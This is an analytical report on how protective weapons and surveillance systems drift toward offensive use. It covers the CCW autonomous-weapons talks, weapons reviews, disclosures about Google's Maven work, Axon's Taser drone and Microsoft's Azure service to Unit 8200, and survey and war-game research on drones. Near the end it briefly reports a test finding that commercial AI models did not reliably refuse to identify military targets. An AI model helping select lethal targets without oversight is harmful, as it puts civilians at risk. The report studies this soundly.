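Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, by January 2026 the chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was revising a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement and consulting observers about it. The group's mandate ran only to the end of 2026, and states had to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace it. SIPRI (2025) called this a critical juncture.

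The convention's member states set its Review Conference for 16 to 20 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, urged them to use the conference to agree to negotiate a binding protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block such an agreement. The United States has opposed a ban, arguing in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

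By the time the conference opened, twelve years of talks had produced a draft but no binding rule. A mandate to negotiate would bind no one until states had agreed on a protocol and joined it. The draft also covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so it excludes drones whose crews fire the missiles and programs that suggest targets to a person.

A second, wider UN process covers military AI. The General Assembly arranged informal exchanges on the subject, held in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch prepared its briefing for them. SIPRI warned in its 2025 report that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with these broader discussions. Targeting software is one subject that could be left out of both.

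### Whether a review has stopped anything

No published case seems to show a weapons review stopping an armed force from arming a protective system, or making it alter one. The closest is the treaty dispute over the Predator, which delayed the missile for about nine weeks, but that was a check for compliance with an arms control treaty rather than a weapons review, and it ended in approval.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that require the review or that the weapons with those features had received waivers. The 2023 revision of the directive kept the waiver, which Human Rights Watch (2023) regards as a significant loophole.

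Another possible explanation, more favourable to the directive, is that programme managers keep an operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid needing three senior signatures. If many managers did that, the directive would have changed a good deal of hardware without a single review, and achieved much of what its drafters wanted. To distinguish this from a rule that never applied, outsiders would need design papers showing that engineers dropped an autonomous mode to avoid the review, and the Pentagon does not publish those.

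Refusals by weapons reviewers probably leave as little public trace as refusals by police chiefs, so the lack of known refusals is weak evidence that reviewers approve everything.

### Secrecy

States have good reasons to keep review files confidential. A proper file records how far a warhead throws fragments, how often the weapon fails and what confuses its sensors. An enemy who learned that a drone's software misses vehicles in fog would move vehicles in fog. Manufacturers would hand over less data if rivals could read it, and lawyers who expected publication might write more cautious and less useful advice. Under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, other members may ask to be told about a state's internal procedures, but not the results of its reviews.

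Nine states described their weapons review procedures for the SIPRI (2017) compendium, answering a questionnaire about who conducts the review and how they interpret Article 36. The answers are self-reported and do not show how often these states refuse a weapon.

Critics reply that a state could publish some details of its reviews without revealing a sensor's weaknesses to an enemy. It could report how many reviews it held in a year, what started each one, and how many ended in approval, conditions or refusal. This would let outsiders see whether lawyers ever review modifications. Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule, objects more fundamentally that giving up human control over force raises ethical and political questions beyond the law of war, which governments should settle together in public rather than leave to national reviewers.

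American law requires the Pentagon to send Congress's defence committees a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year until the end of 2029, and to explain any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. Legislators can read secret material, so this answers most of the argument for secrecy. Because the yearly report covers only autonomous weapons, it need not include a camera drone later armed with a missile that its crew fires, or a program whose labels have come to be used as a target list.

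## Disclosures by employees, journalists and ethics advisers

When a video-labelling program starts to supply target lists, the change may never trigger an official review. The public then learns of the new use only if someone who knows about it talks or a reporter notices a changed document. In the best-known cases, public disclosure came anywhere from immediately to about three and a half years later.

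### Google's staff and Project Maven

Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018, relying on anonymous sources, according to VentureBeat's *Google should listen to its employees*. The Pentagon had created the project in April 2017, so Google's work on it had gone unreported for at most eleven months.

Within weeks, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). They asked Google to cancel its work on Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google had described its part as non-offensive. The employees answered that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Software Ethics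 Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*).

The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and in May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The staff therefore got their first request and part of the second.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras, and most American police forces use its products. In 2022 it had an AI Ethics Board of twelve outsiders, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but Axon had followed its advice to keep face recognition out of the body cameras. In about 2021 Axon asked the board to assess Project Ion, a plan for police to fly a drone carrying a Taser when an officer might otherwise have to shoot someone.

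The drone would count as offensive under this report's definitions because it applies force to a person, but its purpose was to save that person's life. The board's chairman, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Record (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*) that every member understood the appeal of less lethal force from a distance. Police members described people who had been shot and might have lived. But members also feared that an easier weapon would lead police to use force more often, and they doubted that all 18,000 American police agencies would use it well. They voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial.

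A few weeks later, gunmen carried out mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live cameras. A human operator would make every decision to use force. Government Fleet reported that Axon planned to have a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024. The board had never considered the use of the drones in schools, and its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back.

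Nine of the twelve resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives their reasons, which included the plan's constant surveillance and Axon's failure to consult them. At least one of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the earlier trial, so opposition to arming drones was not the only motive. Smith had announced the plan himself, but the resignations revealed that the company's own advisers had just rejected a far more cautious version.

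Axon's interest continued after the pause, and by January 2023 Smith was presenting drone partnerships at a company conference. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive, had replaced the board, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots. That September a spokesperson said the Taser drone was still at an early stage and not for sale.

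Axon appears to have announced no sale of a Taser drone since then. It has moved further into unarmed drones, and in November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) puts the deal at $1.2 billion. If Axon later offered a Taser attachment, police forces that had bought these drones for their cameras could arm them for much less than the price of a complete armed drone, but no public evidence shows that Axon plans to offer one.

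Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal shootings it studied. The company did not share the analysis with The Markup, so outsiders cannot check the figure, but even a small fraction of it would mean many lives saved. Critics have not fully answered this argument. An independent trial, which the four ethics board members in the minority had voted for, could have tested the claim.

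### Phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft rented storage and computing power on Azure, its cloud platform, to the Israeli military under what Microsoft (2025) called "a standard commercial relationship". The case is not a clear example of drift, because the relationship did not begin with a protective product, but it is the best-documented example of how outsiders find out what a military customer is doing with a general-purpose service.

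Microsoft's customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit. A wave of stabbings in 2015, many by young Palestinians unknown to the security services, prompted its interest in collecting communications on a vast scale. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In November 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and by early 2022 engineers from both sides were building a separate area within Azure. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

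Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives, for example by picking up someone who talked of becoming a martyr. Storing calls becomes offensive use when officers use them to choose whom to bomb. Microsoft said it had been helping the unit with cybersecurity and had not known about the surveillance. It also said Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes.

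The Guardian first reported on the Israeli military's reliance on Microsoft in January 2025, according to Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025). Employees protested, and Microsoft fired two of them after one publicly confronted an executive at the company's anniversary event, according to Neowin's *There is no evidence that our tech has harmed civilians in Gaza*. In May, Microsoft said a review that included interviews with dozens of employees had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

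On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Nine days after publication, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

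On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reports, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions of one unit in the ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

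The investigators never opened the stored files and worked instead from Microsoft's own financial records, e-mails and internal documents. The company presumably had many of these in May, so the first review seems to have lacked a precise allegation more than evidence. Because the investigators did not read the files, they could not determine whether the calls had helped to choose targets. Microsoft had a good reason not to open them, since banks and hospitals would not store files with a company that did so whenever a newspaper made an accusation. The Israeli military has denied that Microsoft ever worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

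The Guardian report excerpted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* says that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the calls out of the country within days of the August publication, while Microsoft took 50 days to cut off the services. Microsoft kept much of its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work and, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), licences for Office and Windows.

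Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a new way for employees to report concerns anonymously. It also plans to review how its policies apply when a project's scope changes. A change in scope would be a useful trigger for review, because checks before the contract would probably have missed the change from storing calls to using them to choose targets. The trigger would still depend on someone telling the company that the scope has changed.

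### Detection times

OpenAI removed its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. Anyone with an older copy of the policy could compare the two texts, and The Intercept had asked OpenAI the year before whether it would enforce the ban. That report revealed a change in what OpenAI allowed, whereas in Microsoft's case reporters had to find a new use, which took far longer.

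| Change | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who disclosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google works on Maven | After April 2017 | March 2018 | 11 months at most | Gizmodo, from anonymous sources | Google did not renew the contract |
| Axon plans Taser drones for schools | 2 June 2022 | 2 June 2022 | None | Axon itself, and its advisers revealed their opposition | A pause within four days, but no lasting withdrawal |
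| Unit 8200 stores calls on Azure | Early 2022 | August 2025 | About 3½ years | Three news outlets, from 11 sources and leaked documents | Microsoft disabled some services after 50 days |
| OpenAI drops its military ban | 10 January 2024 | 12 January 2024 | 2 days | The Intercept, from the public text | OpenAI explained the edit and kept it |
| Google agrees to classified work | April 2026 | April 2026 | None, as news leaked before the deal | Press reports | Google kept the contract |

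These delays understate how long a hidden use usually lasts, because uses that nobody has disclosed cannot appear in the table.

### Staff action in 2026

Employees had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, although they acted at more than one company. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse to supply AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, 37 engineers and scientists from the two companies asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). The group, which included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness and public debate about AI.

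The signatories were in effect defending a competitor, even though their own employers could win the business it lost. They signed in a personal capacity and disclosed no hidden use. Various groups filed about a dozen briefs for Anthropic in the Washington case that March, including this one, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic later won in California and lost in Washington, so it is hard to credit the brief with any result.

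Protest had a clearer effect at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI tightened the clause on domestic surveillance within days. Staff and customers complained at the same time, so it is unclear which group prompted the change.

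In April about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. The total later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the 2018 figure. Google signed the contract anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organising harder. Layoffs have also weakened employees' bargaining power, and some staff did not know about the contract or the letter against it. Google could also point to other vendors that had accepted the same terms, and to what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

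### What a disclosure needs

Each of these channels depends on access to information. Google's engineers could object to Maven because they knew what their company was building, while The Intercept needed only a public web page. Axon's advisers had access only because Axon gave it to them. Resigning was their strongest protest, but they could do it only once, and it ended their access. The council that replaced them has published no reports.

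People who have access also need protection from dismissal. Microsoft's anonymous channel helps, but its reports go to the company, which may not want to act. The employees who know the most may also be the least willing to use the channel. Some of the Microsoft engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it, and an intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were.

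Finally, the company has to care about its reputation. Axon sells to public agencies, and Microsoft has customers and regulators in Europe. A ministry's own workshop has no such customers or regulators, so disclosures about it can only have an effect through voters or courts.

### Why classified networks are harder

On a classified network, fewer people know what is happening, and those who do may go to prison for revealing it. Suppose 50 people know that an agency is using a product in a way its maker forbids, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one will talk within a year is 64 per cent. If only five people know, it falls to about 10 per cent. If fear of prosecution also cuts each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, it falls to 1 per cent, and the average wait for a disclosure is about a century. These numbers are invented, and real people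 influence one another, but the example shows why disclosure depends as much on how many people know as on how willing each is to talk.

A company may not know how its AI is used, or may be unable to tell the public. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and asking about it had counted against the company. OpenAI's security-cleared staff can see more, but their clearances forbid them to tell the public. Clearances can also keep information from a company's own headquarters. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft is changing how it oversees employees whose clearances come from foreign governments.

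Secrecy does not always prevent disclosure. Intelligence officers described Unit 8200's secret work to reporters, who could check their accounts against Microsoft's commercial documents. When both the work and the contract are classified, reporters have much less evidence to check an account against, even after a freedom-of-information release, and a cautious editor may not publish.

### Whether the work just moves to another vendor

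A common objection is that exposing a project only moves the work to another company, and there is good evidence for this. Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's analysis of drone footage for Project Maven, and Palantir built the wider Maven system, which was later used to nominate targets. Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings from Microsoft to Amazon.

Exposure can also shift the work to companies that respond less to it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Microsoft and Amazon about their services to the Israeli government, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft stored much of its customer's data in the Netherlands, where European law gave critics some leverage.

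But exposure does change some things. OpenAI kept its contract but changed the terms. More than four years after Axon's advisers resigned, its Taser drone is apparently still not on sale. Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven years. Exposure seems to have the most effect on products that haven't been built and terms that are still open, and the least on storage or image analysis, which a customer can buy elsewhere within weeks.

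Moving a contract to another company may also make the result worse. The Pentagon could fairly argue that the Google engineers who left Maven might have made its early models better at telling a truck from a launcher. Employees may have good moral reasons to refuse to work on a weapon even if someone else builds it, but their refusal does not then protect the people the weapon is aimed at.

Google and OpenAI staff tried to solve this problem with their 2026 letter. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, it urged executives to put aside their differences and "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. If every leading vendor had refused, the Pentagon would have had no better supplier to turn to. OpenAI and Google both signed agreements with the Pentagon.

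## Survey experiments and war games on remote force

The Google and OpenAI staff who signed letters against military work chose to sign them, so the letters are weak evidence of what other people think. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting participants and randomly giving them different versions of a story. If half the participants read about a drone and half about a piloted aircraft, and the groups are large enough, any difference in their answers should come from the type of aircraft. Participants in a survey experiment read and answer alone, usually online, while a team in a war game discusses an invented crisis and agrees on a response.

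### Support for autonomous weapons

People's views on autonomous weapons depend on what a researcher tells them first. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment in which some Americans answered a plain question about such weapons, while others first read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

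The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She pointed out that 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them when asked plainly, and that the favourable stories made people only "somewhat less averse". Horowitz had also offered no story in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. He replied that such stories would probably have increased opposition, and that he wanted to see whether the opposition Carpenter had already found would survive good arguments for the weapons. His participants were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, and did not represent the whole country.

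Both have a point. The experiment shows that a reason can raise support, but not where support would settle after people heard both sides of a debate. Still, it resembles the early stage of many real decisions, when advocates of the new use speak first and give a protective reason for it.

*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a survey in which a majority of Americans opposed these weapons. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, and few mentioned civilians. Members of the armed forces, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and troops on active duty were the most opposed. Active-duty troops' opposition matters because they would have to work beside such weapons and might resist them.

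The largest shift in opinion came from information about mistakes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 American adults read in June 2022 about a United Nations force attacking an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose pilot picks the target and one whose software does. With no information about errors, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when participants read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when they read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to do so. Those odds imply that support rose from 7 per cent to roughly 13 and then 60 per cent. A much larger gap in accuracy added little more support.

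A separate group of 300 people, given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. Much of the initial aversion to the autonomous drone therefore seems to come from beliefs about accuracy, which could change as the technology improves. Accuracy does not explain all of it, because people who thought the two drones equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

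Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting errors changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of attitudes depends on whether they rest on moral conviction and on whether people care about the weapon itself or its results. A lower error rate should not sway someone who objects to any machine deciding to kill.

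### Whether drones make force more popular

The theory of risk transfer predicts that people will approve of force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) tested this with more than 3,000 Americans recruited from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about an American attack in Yemen. Each story paired one of three methods (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with one of four aims: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killing, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, or saving a friendly government from overthrow.

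In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, participants approved of drone strikes more than ground attacks, whatever the aim. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the aim was to stop mass killing. But the differences were small. Using drones instead of ground troops raised support by about as much as the average gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could win majority support for a war when the public was closely divided, but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

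Critics of drones usually assume that making force easier to use leads to worse results. Walsh and Schulzke also present the opposite case, that a government that doesn't fear losing its own troops might stop a massacre it would otherwise ignore, and could order its crews to hold fire whenever civilians were near.

Even this small effect may not come from the drones themselves. Governments do not choose weapons at random, so participants who read that the president is sending drones may guess that the war will be short, or that the place is too dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed that clue by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. In three experiments, support for the attack was then no different for drones than for troops. The earlier result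 still has some practical value, because real voters can draw the same conclusions from a president's choice of weapon.

In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (2025), Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about retaliation for a hypothetical terrorist attack on their own country. Respondents preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, as Americans do. Telling them that drones put their own soldiers in less danger had no significant effect, perhaps because people already know that a drone has no crew. Ethical and moral arguments against the strikes reduced support.

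### War games about a lost aircraft

Drones might also calm a crisis once it has begun. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. These two incidents are weak evidence, since they could have differed in many other ways.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to an attack by an invented country, Katunia, on an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenario was the same for every team except for the aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a similar aircraft whose crew of four died.

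All three teams in the crewed games recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, random assignment would have put the three teams that recommended strikes in the crewed games only once in 35 times. The drone teams joked about their loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to discourage further attacks, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

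Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

These results are compatible with the risk-transfer theory, because Lin-Greenberg studied what happens after a loss and the theory concerns the decision to send the aircraft. The two effects could offset each other. Suppose a country flies 20 crewed patrols a year along a border, and its neighbour shoots one down and suffers a strike in return. With drones, the country flies 100 patrols, and the neighbour, expecting a mild response, shoots down ten. Drones then lead to fewer strikes only if fewer than one in ten drone losses provokes a strike. Four games without a strike are too few to establish that, because if the true rate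 were one in ten, four teams in a row would still hold back about two-thirds of the time. It is plausible that the neighbour would shoot more readily at drones, since players in another of Lin-Greenberg's games were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones than at its crewed aircraft.

His players were also soldiers and defence staff, not elected leaders who answer to voters, and they faced no live opponent. He warns that war games can show that a response is plausible but cannot predict a real crisis.

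### Police robots and drones

Researchers have studied military drones far more than armed police robots, and good survey evidence on the robots is scarce. The nearest study, *A Drone by Any Other Name* (2018), concerns drones in general. It gave 877 Americans short scenarios that varied in the drone's purpose, user and name, and in framing. Support depended on the purpose, the framing and how trustworthy the user seemed, but not on the name.

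This suggests that a protective purpose helps a proposal, but that approval is for a particular purpose and user and may not carry over when either changes. If residents accept a fire brigade's drone for finding lost hikers, that does not mean they accept a police drone that carries tear gas.

The San Francisco votes on lethal robots are a poor substitute for a survey. The people who protested were self-selected, so the votes don't show whether most residents objected to killing by robot or would have accepted it under the conditions in the November text.

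### Polls on military AI in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent poll of attitudes to military AI, a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

In every country, respondents preferred uses that did not involve killing, such as finding supply routes in satellite pictures or recommending safe evacuation routes. The least popular use everywhere was a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The most popular of the three lethal uses was identifying possible targets for future air strikes, which is close to what Maven came to do. Judging by these ratings,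 the public would probably not have been much of an obstacle to Maven's change of purpose. However, respondents answered before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, which may have changed some minds.

The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill was almost unrelated to views on the six uses taken together, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they expected rival countries to have the technology too. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's view of AI would change their view of its military use.

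Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. More Americans worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent). The second finding fits the history of protective systems being turned to attack, in which people have usually chosen the targets.

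The 2026 ratings do not show that opposition to autonomous weapons has softened, although it looked stronger in December 2018, when Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported 22 per cent in favour. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system", and the two polls covered different countries and used different scales.

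### Protective reasons and safer soldiers

A protective reason probably raises approval, judging by Horowitz's experiment and the 2018 drone study. None of the researchers compared approval of the same weapon when described as defensive and as offensive, which would be the cleanest test. Jungherr and colleagues used only the defensive wording, and the autonomous system still came last. A protective label may therefore help without overcoming the objection to a machine that kills unsupervised.

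The evidence on lower risk to one's own side is more mixed than the theory implies.

| Study | Participants | Effect of lower risk to one's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Americans, convenience sample | More support for autonomous weapons |
| Walsh and Schulzke | Over 3,000 Americans | Slightly more support for an attack |
| McDonald and Walsh | Three experiments | No difference once the weather explains the choice |
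| Alparone and colleagues | 5,485 Europeans | Drones preferred, but mentioning the lower risk adds nothing significant |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 players and 158 officers | Milder retaliation after a loss |

Risk to civilians seems to matter at least as much as risk to soldiers. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Americans preferred strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. Someone seeking public approval for an autonomous weapon would do better to claim that it was accurate than that it kept soldiers safe.

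### Invented stories and real institutions

*Algorithmic Aversion?* told participants each drone's error rate, which they could take as fact, and that figure affected their opinions more than anything else. The American military has said that it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI, so nobody can calculate such a rate for Maven. An official or a vendor could still announce a reassuring figure, and the experiment suggests that it would persuade many people.

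The public also had no say in most of the case histories, so its approval cannot explain much about the decisions to use the Dallas robot or arm the Predator. The rise in support that Walsh and Schulzke measured seems far too small to explain the hundreds of American drone strikes outside battlefields. Secrecy and the preferences of a few leaders are likelier causes, and surveys of voters don't measure either one.

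In other respects the experimental results match the real cases well. The Dallas police chief defended the killing there by citing the danger to his officers. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs.

The active-duty troops who opposed autonomous weapons in 2013 would not necessarily have objected to the mine that soldiers strapped to a robot in Iraq, or to the guns that Ukrainian units mount on robot carts, because soldiers steered those machines and chose the targets themselves. None of the nine countries in the 2026 poll was fighting off an invasion, and people in a country that is may answer differently.

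Professional resistance is also hard to measure with a questionnaire, because an officer can object to a hypothetical weapon without risk, while objecting to a real one may damage a career. Refusals built into AI models are another possible obstacle, but *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reported that, in a November 2026 test by Vals AI, commercial models did not reliably refuse to identify military targets.

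All of these studies asked about a finished proposal, but drift often happens gradually. The theory of small steps predicts that people will accept in stages what they would reject all at once. A researcher could test this by asking half of a sample directly whether police may send a robot to kill a barricaded gunman, and asking the other half whether the robot may carry a camera, then a telephone, then tear gas, and finally an explosive. If the second group approved the explosive more often, the steps themselves would have contributed to the approval.
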